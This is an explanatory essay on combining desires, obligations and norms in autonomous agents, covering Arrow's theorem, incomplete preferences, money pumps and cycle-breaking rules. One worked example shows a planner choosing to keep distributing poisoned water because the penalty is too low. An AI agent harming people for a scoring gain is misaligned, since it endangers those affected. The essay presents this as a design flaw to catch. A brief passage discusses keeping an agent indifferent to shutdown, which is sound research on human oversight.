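| Source | Amazon | eBay | El Cheapo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desires | 7.1 | 0 | 10 |
| Obligations | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Norms | 4 | 10 | 0 |
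| Total with equal weights | 21.1 | 15 | 10 |

The desire scores come from the prices. Amazon is $5 cheaper than eBay and the prices span $7, so Amazon scores 5/7 of 10, or 7.1. The two middle scores in the other rows are illustrative.

With equal weights, the agent pays Amazon. If desires and obligations each have a weight of 1 and norms have a weight of n, Amazon scores 17.1 + 4n and eBay scores 5 + 10n. eBay then wins if 6n is more than 12.1, so n must be slightly more than 2. At n = 2, Amazon wins by 25.1 to 25, and at n = 2.1, eBay wins by 26 to 25.5.

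This threshold looks more precise than it is. If Amazon scored 8 points under the norms instead of 4, the suppliers would still rank in the same order under the norms, but the norms would need a weight of just over 6 for eBay to win, so the designer has to justify the scores as well as the weights.

In *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017) built a planner that works this way. It adds up the values of the goals a plan achieves, subtracts the penalties for the norms the plan violates, and selects a plan with the highest total. In their earthquake scenario, running a hospital is worth 25 and organising a survivors' camp is worth 18. The penalty is 5 for building a shelter too soon after a shock, and 10 for failing to stop distributing water for two time units after detecting poison in it.

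Suppose the agent can achieve both goals only by violating both norms. That plan scores 43 − 15 = 28, while running just the hospital and violating nothing scores 25, so the agent would continue to distribute poisoned water for a gain of 3 points. The designer could raise the penalty for that violation or make the norm a hard constraint that no plan may break. Either way, somebody has to notice beforehand that a penalty of 10 is too low.

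#### Comparing strengths across sources

Arrow left strengths of preference out of his framework because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Combining sources within one agent is less of a problem, since the same user may both pay the fee and lose reputation. But the agent still has to compare differences within a source, such as saving $2 and saving $7, and make trade-offs between sources, such as whether saving $7 is worth a public loss of reputation.

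Doyle and Wellman explain that the first comparison alone does not help and the second alone leads only to almost dictatorial methods, but the two together make weighted sums possible. They suspect that designers will find supplying the numbers for these sums too much work, and they note that people often have no clear intuition about comparisons between criteria. They suggest that a program might learn useful numbers from experience.

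Grades require less information. Each source could grade every option as excellent, good, acceptable or poor, and the agent could compare options by their middle grades. Suppose Amazon gets "good" from desires and obligations and "acceptable" from norms, while eBay gets "acceptable" from desires and obligations and "excellent" from norms. Amazon's middle grade is "good" and eBay's is "acceptable", so Amazon ranks higher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that this method satisfies versions of all Arrow's conditions adapted to grades, provided the number of voters is odd.

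Grades still have to mean roughly the same thing across sources. If "good" is easier to get from desires than from norms, the grades may contain no more usable information than rankings, and a result closely related to Arrow's theorem applies again. The middle grade also ignores how bad the lowest one is. An option that two sources grade "good" keeps that grade even if the third grades it "poor" because it would kill somebody.

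#### Scales and weights that change

Rescaling each source's scores to run from 0 to 10 can make the choice between two options depend on a third. Suppose desires have a weight of 3 and the other sources a weight of 1. Amazon scores 35.3, El Cheapo 30 and eBay 15, so the agent pays Amazon. If the eBay seller then withdraws the book and the designer rescales the remaining scores, Amazon becomes the more expensive option. Its desire score drops from 7.1 to 0, while its norm score rises from 4 to 10. El Cheapo now wins by 30 to 20, although nothing about either supplier has changed.

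A fixed scale prevents this. The designer could give 10 points to a free book and 0 to one that costs the whole $50 budget. El Cheapo would then score 2.4 on desires and Amazon 2, whether or not eBay was available. The gap between their scores would also be small, as it probably should be when their prices differ by only $2. The stretched scale gives the cheapest supplier 10 and the most expensive 0, however much their prices differ.

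Dignum and colleagues object that fixed weights do not reflect the situation. Gaining $10 matters less to someone with a higher income, and an obligation matters more if the agent knows, likes or trusts the other party. A designer can let the weights depend on such facts. With the scores in the table, a weight of 1.5 for norms and a weight of 1 for obligations, Amazon wins if desires also have a weight of 1, but eBay wins if their weight is below about 0.56. The same agent could then pay Amazon for a student and eBay for a wealthy user. The designer would still have to decide how quickly the weight of money should fall as income rises.

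### Counting the cancellation fee once

Majority rule, the Borda count and equally weighted scores all favour paying Amazon, but that choice is hard to defend against paying El Cheapo. Either way, the agent defaults on eBay and damages the user's public reputation. Paying Amazon costs $40 and causes some trouble with El Cheapo, while paying El Cheapo costs $38, including Amazon's fee, and avoids that trouble. Unless the delivery date or a norm favours Amazon, paying El Cheapo is better on every point where the two options differ.

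Amazon does so well because its $10 fee affects two of the rankings. In the desire ranking, the fee raises the total cost of paying either of the other suppliers. In the obligation ranking, it is why Amazon comes first.

If the designer leaves the fee out of the desires, the costs are $28 for El Cheapo, $35 for eBay and $40 for Amazon. eBay then ranks above Amazon on desires and norms, and above El Cheapo on obligations and norms. If the designer instead leaves the fee out of the obligations, only the other penalties count there. Paying eBay then ranks first on obligations because it causes only the trouble with El Cheapo. It also ranks first on norms, so Rule 2 applies. The agent pays eBay in both cases, and neither result depends on the assumed order of Amazon and El Cheapo under the norms.

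But this does not settle the matter in eBay's favour, because the loss of public reputation also counts twice, as a penalty under obligations and as the reason for the norm about public commitments. Methods that count sources work best when the sources rest on separate considerations, and these overlap.

Listing each consequence once and comparing the totals would be cleaner. Paying eBay costs $45 and causes some trouble with El Cheapo, while paying El Cheapo costs $38 and causes a public loss of reputation. The agent should therefore pay eBay if avoiding the public loss is worth more than $7 plus the trouble, and otherwise pay El Cheapo. This comparison leaves out any harm to the community beyond the user's own loss, which the designer would have to add separately. The user can probably answer a question about $7 more easily than one about the relative weight of norms and desires.

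### Renegotiating the debts

In the original story, the agent avoids the choice. It persuades Amazon to waive the cancellation fee. It then offers to pay eBay, but discovers that the seller has misdescribed the book, so it can cancel the bid. Finally, it orders through El Cheapo for $28. Dignum and colleagues conclude that the agent has fulfilled all its norms, obligations and desires.

None of the methods for combining orderings would have found this solution, because they take the options and penalties as given. Doyle and Wellman explicitly leave out processes such as negotiation and persuasion, which may change the orderings before the decision. A designer has to provide for these separately, for example by having the agent check whether it can easily remove a penalty before it decides which debt to default on. Asking Amazon for a waiver takes one message and could save $10.

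The end of the story depends on luck, since the agent could not have expected the seller's mistake, but Amazon's waiver would have helped even without that mistake. Once Amazon drops its fee, cancelling the order there costs nothing, so the worst remaining penalty is the public loss of reputation at eBay. Obligations and norms now both favour paying eBay, so Rule 2 gives an answer. If the seller had described the book correctly, the agent would have paid $35 and defaulted only on El Cheapo, where nobody else would see it.

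## Choosing goals when the ordering is incomplete

Combining the sources by unanimity avoids the impossibility in Arrow's theorem but leaves gaps in the ordering. Gaps also appear when an agent type leaves two sources unranked, or when nobody has considered a particular pair of motives. In an example used for BOID, an agent has an obligation to work and a desire to swim. It can't do both in one afternoon, and its priorities don't rank the obligation against the desire. Waiting would use up the afternoon, so the program needs a way to choose goals without a ranking.

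### Telling a gap from a tie

The agent's choices do not show whether it ranks working and swimming equally or has not ranked them against each other. In both cases it prefers neither, and it may work one Saturday and swim the next. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) notes that Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, discussed this difficulty in 1954.

A small improvement to one option can distinguish a tie from a gap, as the cut in Amazon's fee did in the book example. Suppose the office starts giving a $5 lunch voucher to everyone who comes in on Saturday. If working and swimming were tied, the voucher would make working the better choice. If the agent still prefers neither, its ordering has a gap.

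The philosopher Joseph Raz proposed this test in 1986. His version, quoted by Andersson and Herlitz in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), is to check whether some third option could beat one of the two without beating the other. Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems*, applies the test to a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, where adding a dollar to the egg might well not settle the matter.

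Five dollars may be too little to settle how the agent spends Saturday, while $500 would probably be enough. Varying the amount is more informative. *Is incommensurability vagueness?* (Broome, 1997) does this with two careers, one offering adventure and the other offering security at an income that rises smoothly from very low to very high. The secure career is better at the highest incomes and worse at the lowest. If there is exactly one income in between at which neither career is better, the two are tied at that income. If there is a range of such incomes, the ordering has a gap.

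Suppose the agent's range runs from a $40 cost for working to a $60 bonus for working. The agent swims if the cost is above $40, works if the bonus is above $60, and has no preference in between.

The test relies on transitivity. Somebody might claim to be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and also between the free trip to Austin and a trip to Boston that costs $1. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, replies that such indifference leaves a person open to the same exploitation as a gap, so calling it a tie doesn't avoid the problem. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out exactly when such tests reveal incompleteness and conclude that the result need not threaten rational choice. For example, the agent can discard working without a voucher and choose between working with one and swimming, since neither is worse than any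 other option.

Priority numbers cannot leave two goals unranked against each other. If "work" and "swim" both have the number 2, they are tied, so if "work with a voucher" has a higher number than "work", it also ranks above "swim". A designer who wants to leave a pair unranked has to list the ranked pairs instead and omit that one.

### Incomparability, parity and vagueness

Philosophers disagree about what a gap is. Raz holds that the two options are *incomparable*, meaning that neither is better, they are not equally good, and no other comparison holds between them.

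Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls being *on a par*. Her "chaining argument" is roughly as follows. Swimming is clearly better than working if working costs $500, so the two options are comparable. Lowering that cost by one dollar should not make them incomparable, so if it falls a dollar at a time, they are still comparable when it reaches zero. At that point neither is better and they are not equally good, so they must stand in some other relation.

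The argument resembles the old puzzle about a heap of sand, in which removing one grain never stops the sand from being a heap, yet the heap eventually disappears. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable with" in the same way. Chang anticipates this objection and denies that the phrase is vague, but Elson thinks her defence fails.

Broome thinks the vagueness is in "better than" itself. His collapsing principle says that if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. Suppose the agent's gap has a blurred upper edge, so that at a bonus of about $60 it is neither true nor false that working is better, but still false that swimming is better. The principle then implies that working is better, which contradicts the assumption that the edge is blurred. So if it is false throughout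 the gap that either option is better, the gap must have sharp edges, and a single cent would take the agent from having no preference to having a clear one.

Broome finds it more plausible that, for many comparisons, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" are both neither true nor false throughout the range. He defends the principle with an example from Canberra, where each new suburb is named after the greatest Australian who does not yet have one. He argues that if it is false that Wye was greater than Exe, but not false that Exe was greater than Wye, then Exe should obviously get the suburb. The example is not decisive, because the committee could have a good reason to favour Exe even if it is not true that Exe was greater.

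These accounts suggest different designs. If the options are incomparable, the agent can only pick one. If they are on a par, the agent has made a comparison and can cite its result. It cannot store that result by giving each option a range of values, since Chang proves in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that such ranges are incompatible with parity. If "better" is vague, the agent would most naturally store a set of complete orderings, each of which makes "better" precise in one acceptable way.

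Whichever account is right, the designer should first check that the comparison states the respects in which the options are compared. Chang points out that one thing can be better than another only in some respect. Working is better than swimming for the agent's reliability and worse for its enjoyment, and the ordering has a gap only when both count.

### How the candidate goal sets multiply

BOID treats the two unranked rules like rules with the same priority number, so it produces two candidate goal sets, one containing "work" and the other "swim". As with ties, the number of sets doubles with each further independent conflict, so ten such Saturdays produce 1,024 sets. If the agent could also visit a friend each Saturday, with no ranking among the three options, ten Saturdays would produce 59,049 sets.

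If the Saturdays are independent, the program doesn't need to build all these sets. It can store ten pairs of goals and settle each pair separately. This stops working when the choices affect one another. If the agent can afford at most three swims, 176 of the 1,024 combinations remain, and the program has to consider the Saturdays together to identify them.

### Six ways to choose on Saturday

To compare the possible responses, suppose there are two pools. The agent ranks the outdoor pool above the indoor one, which is crowded, but ranks neither against working. Staying at home satisfies neither motive, so it ranks below everything else. The office and both pools are in town, and the agent lives outside it.

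An agent that adopts only a best option, meaning one at least as good as all the others, adopts no goal here, because working and swimming outdoors are not ranked against each other. It therefore stays at home, which is the only option that ranks last in terms of both its obligation and its desire. The other responses are all meant to avoid this outcome.

| Response | Goal adopted on Saturday |
|---|---|
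| Pick any maximal option | Work, or swim outdoors |
| Adopt only the goals common to all candidate sets | Go into town |
| Adopt "one or the other" | Work or swim |
| Compare under every way of completing the ordering | Work, or swim outdoors |
| Keep the existing goal | Whichever the agent already had |
| Ask whoever set the priorities | Whatever the answer is |

**Picking a maximal option** is Sen's approach to incomplete orderings. It rules out the indoor pool and staying at home, and lets the agent toss a coin between the remaining two. Gustafsson says only that neither choice is irrational, rather than that both are rationally permitted, but he adds that the difference does not affect his arguments.

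When a program picks at random between unranked goals, the main danger is that it picks again every time it updates its goals. It could set out for the office, turn back for the pool, and keep switching without reaching either. A random choice is also hard to defend when the stakes are high. If the ordering doesn't rank two medical treatments against each other, the patient would probably not want a machine to pick one at random.

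If the agent adopts only the goals that both candidate sets share, it goes into town but has nothing to do there, because its only reasons for the trip were the two goals it did not adopt. If the office and the pools were in opposite directions, the sets would have no goal in common and the agent would again stay at home. This method is useful for preparation. If the agent expects to learn by the time it arrives whether the office is open, catching the bus now keeps both options available.

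The agent can adopt the goal "work or swim", which every candidate goal set satisfies and staying at home does not. But it must do one or the other to achieve this goal, so the choice passes to the planner. A planner that selects whichever plan takes the least effort may choose the indoor pool because it is nearer the bus stop, even though the agent prefers the outdoor one. Also, an agent that swims has fully achieved "work or swim", so its record will not show that it broke an obligation.

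An agent can complete the ordering in every possible way and reject only the options that never come first. Here, three strict rankings fit what the agent already prefers. Working can come above both pools, between them or below both, and staying at home is always last. Working and swimming outdoors each come first in at least one ranking, so the agent keeps both. These are again the maximal options, and this method always selects the maximal options when the set of options is finite and the preferences contain no cycles.

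Counting the rankings in which each goal comes first is a poor way to choose between goals, because the case for swimming can then become stronger just by adding another bad place to swim. Swimming outdoors comes first in two of the three rankings. If a third pool opens that is even worse than the indoor one, there are four rankings, and swimming outdoors comes first in three of them.

Completions can also assign numbers to outcomes, which lets the agent compare gambles. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) describes the usual approach, in which a set of utility functions represents the agent's preferences. Each function values a gamble at the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The agent prefers one gamble to another if every function in the set gives the first a higher value.

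This can have an odd result. Suppose the agent could also take a laptop to the poolside, where it would do a little work and have a short swim. Score the options as follows:

| | Working | Swimming | Laptop at the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Desire | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The agent has no settled weights for the two rows, so it has one utility function for each way of dividing a total weight of 1 between them. A fair coin toss between working and swimming is worth 5 under all of these functions and the laptop is worth 4, so the agent prefers the toss. But it prefers neither working nor swimming to the laptop, so whichever way the coin lands, it gets an option it does not prefer to the laptop it turned down.

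A principle called Negative Dominance forbids this. It allows a preference for one gamble over another only if some possible result of the preferred gamble is better than some possible result of the other. The 2023 paper proves that, when incomplete preferences cover a rich enough range of outcomes, this principle conflicts with the standard Independence axiom, which requires a preference between two gambles to hold when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. The paper favours giving up Independence, which would mean developing a new decision theory for incomplete preferences.

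**Keeping the existing goal.** If the agent already intends to swim, it swims unless another option is better. This keeps it from spending the afternoon on the bus, and there can be a reason for it beyond inertia. Andersson and Herlitz suggest that where morality and self-interest do not settle a choice, other criteria can apply, such as fit with one's earlier choices. They mention Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the French resistance and looking after his mother, and who could shape the person he became by choosing.

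The method gives no answer when neither goal came first. Otherwise, the outcome depends on the order in which the motives arose. The method can also turn one choice into a permanent policy. If swimming becomes a standing goal for every Saturday, the agent may never fulfil its obligation, even though choosing to swim on any one Saturday was not wrong.

The agent can ask the person who set the priorities, who may know something that the ordering leaves out, such as that the work is due on Monday. But that person may not be available before the pool closes at five, in which case the agent needs one of the other methods. They may also have no ranking of the two goals themselves. If the agent insists on an answer and stores it as a permanent priority, a remark like "oh, go swimming, then" could decide later conflicts that the person never had in mind. It is safer to record the answer as a decision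 about this Saturday only.

### The money pump for gaps

Picking maximal options one at a time can cost an agent money. A *money pump* is a series of trades, each allowed by the agent's preferences, that leaves it worse off than before. The best-known versions exploit cyclic preferences, but Chang described one in 1997 that requires only a gap in the ordering.

Suppose the agent needs a desk pass to work on Saturday and a ticket to swim, and it holds a desk pass.

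1. A trader offers the ticket in exchange for the pass. The agent does not prefer working to swimming, so it may accept.
2. The trader offers the pass back in exchange for the ticket and $5. The agent does not prefer swimming to working at a cost of $5, so it may accept again.

The agent now has the pass it started with and $5 less. If a $5 difference is never enough to decide its choice, the trader can repeat the offers, and ten rounds will cost the agent $50. If the agent had ranked working and swimming equally, it would have refused at step 2, because paying $5 would have made working worse than swimming.

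The agent's preferences allow these trades but do not require them. It can keep the ticket at step 2, and then the trader has only exchanged a ticket for a pass. Gustafsson agrees that this makes the scheme an unreliable way to make money, but he still regards an agent that accepts both offers as irrational, since it paid for something it could have kept for nothing.

### Refusing anything worse than what the agent gave up

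Thornley replies by giving the agent a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has turned down. After giving up the free desk pass, the agent refuses to buy it back for $5. Refusing does not go against its preferences, because it never preferred working at a cost of $5 to swimming.

He argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what trades it will be offered, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent gives up A and then has to choose between B and C. It prefers B to C, but the policy rules out B because B is worse than A. Since the agent's strict preferences are transitive, C is also worse than A. An agent that could foresee being left with only B and C would therefore not have given up A.

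The condition about knowing the trades in advance matters because without it the policy can forbid every option the agent has. Suppose the agent swaps its pass for the ticket, and the pool then closes unexpectedly. The agent can stay at home or buy the pass back for $5. Both options are worse than the free pass it gave up, so the policy forbids both, although paying the $5 is the sensible choice. A designer should therefore suspend the policy when the agent's options change in a way it could not have foreseen.

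Gustafsson's main objection to such replies concerns sunk costs. At step 2, the free pass is no longer available. The agent has to choose between swimming and working at a cost of $5, and it has no preference between them. It is hard to see why having lost the free pass should make one of these choices irrational. He thinks the mistake was accepting the offer at step 1, because that is when the agent gave up something better than what it ended up with. A cautious agent would refuse the swap, since it could end up with something worse than the pass but nothing better.

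Gustafsson describes two further schemes in which caution does not protect the agent. In one, the agent must choose between two counters. The left counter offers a free ticket or a pass for $5, and the right counter offers a free pass or a ticket for $5. Whichever counter it chooses, the agent may end up paying for something that was free at the other.

The other scheme, which he calls the Precaution Money Pump, exploits the agent's caution. The agent again starts with its pass and knows about all four offers from the beginning. Accepting any offer ends the sequence.

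| Step | If the agent accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It works and has paid $5 | It goes to step 2 |
| 2 | It works and has paid $10 | It goes to step 3 |
| 3 | It swims and has paid nothing | It goes to step 4 |
| 4 | It swims and has paid $5 | It works and has paid nothing |

The agent reasons backwards:

- At step 4 it might do either, because it does not rank working for nothing against swimming for $5.
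- At step 3 it would therefore accept. Refusing might lead to the same swim for $5 and could not lead to anything it prefers to a free swim.
- At step 2 the choice is in effect between working for $10 and swimming for nothing. It might do either.
- At step 1 it accepts and pays $5, because refusing might lead to working for $10 and could not lead to anything it prefers to working for $5.

So the agent pays $5 to keep a pass it could have kept by refusing every offer. Unlike the simpler scheme, this one leaves a cautious agent no choice.

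Thornley's policy still works here. If the agent refuses to pay $5 at step 1, it cannot pay $10 at step 2. If it refuses the free swim at step 3, it cannot pay for a swim at step 4. It ends up working or swimming without paying anything.

Gustafsson accepts that a rule of this kind would block the scheme if rationality required agents to follow it. He considers a similar rule, under which an agent sticks to its plan unless it prefers to abandon it, and argues that rationality does not require this. Suppose the agent planned to refuse everything and has reached step 4. It originally had no preference between working for nothing and paying $5 to swim. It left the $5 swim out of its plan only because a free swim was available, which is no longer true. So it has no reason left to avoid the $5 swim, and choosing it would not be irrational.

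The agent could instead care about its history and prefer swimming to "working for $5 when it could have worked for nothing". Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about this for its own sake.

These are good objections to the claim that every rational agent with gaps must follow Thornley's policy. They matter less to a designer, who can program the agent to follow it. Even if paying $5 at step 4 would have been equally rational, the agent won't pay if its program excludes that option. Thornley makes a similar distinction. He disputes the argument that advanced artificial agents will come to maximise expected utility because they would otherwise be open to exploitation. That is a prediction about what such agents will do, and it fails if they can protect themselves in some other way.

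Another objection is that the policy protects the agent by removing the gaps in its preferences in practice. A commenter on *Invulnerable incomplete preferences* argues that an agent following a rule of this kind chooses a plan at the start and then acts as though its preferences were complete. The commenter wants an agent that does not rank having its shutdown button pressed against not having it pressed, and fears that choosing a plan would remove this gap.

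In the Saturday example, an agent that has given up its free pass behaves as though it preferred swimming to working for $5. But the effect depends on what it gave up. An otherwise identical agent that started with the ticket could pay $5 to exchange it for a pass, because it has never turned down anything better. This dependence on history is probably harmless for an agent that only has to choose between working and swimming, but it is more serious if the designer wanted the gap to last.

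### Whether a gap needs filling

An agent can choose between working and swimming without ranking them, so its choice does not show that its preferences are complete. This weakens the usual defence of complete preferences, which is that people make choices in the end. *Constructive Decision Theory* reports that Savage, Robert Aumann and others argued that rationality does not require completeness. It also lists ordinary reasons why people fail to settle a comparison: they may not see the options clearly, may lack the time to work out an answer, or may not have a full list of what they could choose.

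A designer should try to fill gaps that have these causes. If the agent has no ranking because nobody told it when the work is due, it should find out. Gustafsson would not call this a gap, because he takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them. On his view, a person has a gap only if they would still rank neither option at least as high as the other after comparing them. He adds that completeness requires only a method that produces a ranking when needed, not a stored ranking of every pair, just as a calculator can add numbers without storing every sum.

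Sometimes the user has all the relevant information, has thought about it, and still has no preference between working and swimming, even when working comes with a voucher. The gap in the ordering then accurately reflects what they value, and filling it would make the agent less faithful to them. If the designer gives the obligation and the desire equal weight, the agent will work every Saturday for the sake of a $5 voucher, and if the designer ranks the obligation higher, the agent will never choose to swim, however good the swim would be.

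A gap in the ordering can cause trouble for other people even when it accurately reflects the agent's preferences. A colleague relying on the agent's work needs to know whether it will come in, and a report that the agent has no preference is not much help. The designer can add a default without changing the ordering: when an obligation and a desire are unranked, the agent fulfils the obligation and tells the other party in advance if that changes. With the range given earlier, the agent would work at any cost up to $40 and swim if working cost more, whereas a fixed hierarchy with obligations on top would make it work at any price.

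## Detecting and repairing cycles in the ordering

An agent with gaps in its ordering can still find an option that nothing beats, as long as the ordering has no cycles. In a cycle, each option loses to another, and this can happen even when every source ranks the options sensibly. The book-buying agent has a cycle if its norms rank El Cheapo above Amazon. That ranking is easy to defend because the agent promised El Cheapo an order and the broker did the work. Amazon's terms let a customer cancel for a fee, so an agent that cancels and pays the fee has arguably broken no commitment to Amazon.

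| Source | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desires | El Cheapo | Amazon | eBay |
| Obligations | Amazon | eBay | El Cheapo |
| Norms | eBay | El Cheapo | Amazon |

By majority, Amazon still beats eBay and eBay still beats El Cheapo, but El Cheapo now beats Amazon on desires and norms, which creates a cycle.

In *p-orderings*, Aazami and Bray (2025) credit Condorcet with first observing such cycles in the eighteenth century. Three sources can strictly rank three suppliers in 216 ways, 12 of which produce a cycle.

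### Cycles that need no vote

Cycles can also arise when several groups contribute norms. Dignum and colleagues note that an agent's different roles may bring conflicting norms. Suppose a lecturer's department puts marking before office hours, a student charter puts office hours before research meetings, and her research group puts meetings before marking. Each rule ranks a different pair of duties, so a program that checks one pair at a time finds no contradiction, even though the three rules together form a cycle that leaves her with no duty to do first.

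A single source can produce a cycle if its rankings of different pairs rest on different grounds. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, a candidate chooses among three contracts: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 and assistant professor at $6,000. She prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each step up in rank costs only $500. But she prefers assistant to full, because the $1,000 difference in pay is large. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, traces the example to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes.

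A programmer could easily write such a cycle into the agent's desires. Suppose the rule is "ignore price differences under $6 and choose the faster delivery", and eBay delivers in one day for $45, Amazon in two for $40 and El Cheapo in three for $38. The agent then prefers eBay to Amazon and Amazon to El Cheapo for their speed, but prefers El Cheapo to eBay because it is $7 cheaper.

### How the order of comparison decides

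No supplier in the majority cycle is maximal. An agent that adopts only maximal options therefore pays nobody and defaults on all three debts. An agent that keeps switching to whatever beats its current choice never stops switching.

Many programs would avoid both problems by comparing two options, discarding the loser and comparing the winner with the next option. This always produces a result, but the result depends on where the program starts.

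| First comparison | Winner | Next opponent | Supplier paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Cheapo and Amazon | El Cheapo | eBay | eBay |
| Amazon and eBay | Amazon | El Cheapo | El Cheapo |
| eBay and El Cheapo | eBay | Amazon | Amazon |

The supplier left out of the first comparison always wins. If the program compares the suppliers in alphabetical order, it pays El Cheapo, and a supplier that knew this could improve its chances by changing its name.

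With a fourth option, the agent can choose something that all three sources rank below another available option. Suppose it could also pay Amazon a day late, which every source ranks just below paying Amazon on time. The program first compares paying Amazon on time with paying El Cheapo, and El Cheapo wins. eBay then beats El Cheapo, and paying Amazon late beats eBay because it ranks higher by both desires and obligations. The agent therefore pays Amazon late, although it could have paid on time.

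### What happens inside BOID

BOID's published procedure uses numerical priorities, so it has no step for dealing with a cycle. Suppose a designer replaces the numbers with the majority relation. Three applicable rules then form a cycle: "pay El Cheapo" ranks above "pay Amazon", which ranks above "pay eBay", which ranks above "pay El Cheapo".

1. The agent starts with one set, which contains its observations.
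2. It would keep this set unchanged if no rule applied, but three do.
3. It would otherwise extend the set with the conclusion of a highest-ranked rule. Each rule has another above it, so there is no such rule, and the agent carries nothing forward.
4. The next pass starts with no sets and ends with no sets. Since nothing has changed, the loop stops.

The agent has lost its only candidate goal set, including the observations in it. It would also lose any unrelated goal that a higher-ranked rule had already added, such as renewing the user's passport. The program reports no error, and the fault may stay hidden for months, until the agent owes all three suppliers at once.

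Numerical priorities cannot form a cycle, but somebody has to assign them. A designer who gives El Cheapo 3, Amazon 2 and eBay 1 has overruled the two sources that put eBay above El Cheapo, and the program contains no record of this. A later programmer will probably read the numbers as an ordinary ranking on which the sources agreed.

### Finding the cycle

To detect a cycle, a program can treat each comparison as an arrow from the winner to the loser. It starts at any option and follows the arrows, marking each option on its current path. If an arrow leads back to a marked option, the program has found a cycle, here from El Cheapo to Amazon to eBay and back to El Cheapo. If a path ends, the program backs up and tries the arrows it has not yet followed, so it uses each arrow only once. Even with a thousand options and every pair compared, there are only 499,500 arrows to follow.

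If every pair has a winner, the program can detect a cycle more quickly by counting how many others each option beats. Without a cycle, all the counts differ, so three options would score 2, 1 and 0. In the book example, each supplier beats exactly one other, so the suppliers form a cycle.

The search should print the whole cycle, because the designer may be able to remove its cause. For example, the majority cycle disappears if the designer counts Amazon's cancellation fee only once, because eBay then beats both rivals. The programmer's rule about price and speed needs one formula that trades dollars against days in every pair. The lecturer needs to know which of her three groups has the most authority. When the designer cannot find a cause to remove, or the agent meets the cycle while running, the program needs a way to break the cycle.

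### Refusing a comparison or declaring a tie

The simplest repair is to reject any comparison that would close a cycle. Before the program stores "eBay beats El Cheapo", it checks whether a chain of stored comparisons already leads from El Cheapo to eBay. If the designer has already entered the other two majorities, "El Cheapo beats Amazon" and "Amazon beats eBay", they form such a chain and the program rejects the third. The ordering is then El Cheapo, Amazon, eBay.

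This is how desires rank the suppliers. One source opposes each majority in this cycle, and refusing a majority leaves the opposing source's ranking. The agent therefore follows one source in full, whichever comparison the designer enters last. The outcome depends on the order of entry, much as it depended on the order of comparison before, but the designer is present when the refusal happens and can object.

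Another repair treats all members of a cycle as tied, which avoids favouring any source but can discard too much. When paying Amazon late is an option, all four options form a cycle: on-time payment beats late payment, late payment beats eBay, eBay beats El Cheapo, and El Cheapo beats on-time payment. Treating them as tied would let the agent pay late again.

The Uncovered-Choice Rule in *Money-Pump Arguments* prevents this. It rejects an option if another option beats it and everything it beats. Late payment beats only eBay, and on-time payment beats both, so the rule rejects late payment and permits the other three.

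A tie also breaks too easily. If eBay cut its price by one dollar, it would rank first, even though every source would still rank the three suppliers as before. Recording a gap instead of a tie avoids this.

### Dropping the narrowest majority

Ranked pairs, a voting method that Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, uses the size of each majority to decide what to drop. It takes the majorities from largest to smallest and accepts each one unless it would close a cycle with those already accepted. Aazami and Bray work through an election with four candidates and these margins:

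| Margin | Result | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | A beats C | Yes |
| 9 | C beats D | Yes |
| 7 | D beats A | No, because A is already above D through C |
| 5 | B beats C | Yes |
| 3 | B beats D | Yes |
| 1 | A beats B | Yes |

The final order is A, B, C, D.

The method cannot settle the book example, because all three majorities have a margin of one. The same is true of any cycle of three options when three equally weighted sources give strict rankings. Each majority then has a margin of either one or three, and a margin of three would rule out the cycle. If every source ranks x above y, the two or more sources that rank y above z must also rank x above z. That leaves at most one source to rank z above x, and the cycle needs at least two.

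Ranked pairs therefore needs a tiebreaker. According to *The River Method* (2025), equal margins are rare with many voters, and Tideman's original version used a fixed but arbitrary tiebreaker. With three sources, that tiebreaker would decide every cycle of three options. *Cost-Free Neutrality for the River Method* (2025) notes that such tiebreakers usually favour some options from the start. A fairer version tries every order of the tied majorities and keeps every option that wins under at least one order. In the book example, it keeps all three suppliers. In general, deciding whether an option wins this way is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

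Unequal weights resolve the cycle. If norms have four votes, obligations three and desires two, eBay beats El Cheapo by 5, El Cheapo beats Amazon by 3 and Amazon beats eBay by 1. Ranked pairs drops the last result, which leaves the order eBay, El Cheapo, Amazon, the same as the norms' ranking. In this kind of cycle, the heaviest source always opposes the narrowest majority. So when the three rankings form a cycle, the agent follows its heaviest source, as it would under a fixed hierarchy with that source on top.

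### Reversing as little as possible

The Kemeny rule, which dates from 1959, selects the complete ranking that disagrees with the sources on the fewest pairs, counting a pair once for each source that orders it differently.

In the book example, the ranking from desires has no disagreements with desires, two with obligations and two with norms, for a total of four. The rankings from obligations and norms also total four, and the other three possible rankings total five each. Kemeny therefore rules out half of the rankings, but the agent still has to choose among its three sources.

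Kemeny and ranked pairs can disagree when margins differ. Aazami and Bray relate them through a family of rules that give a ranking a penalty of mᵖ for each majority of margin m it reverses, then choose the ranking with the lowest total penalty. As p approaches 0, the total penalty becomes the number of reversed majorities, which gives Slater's rule. At p = 1, the rule is Kemeny. When p is large enough, it is ranked pairs, provided the margins are all different and none is zero.

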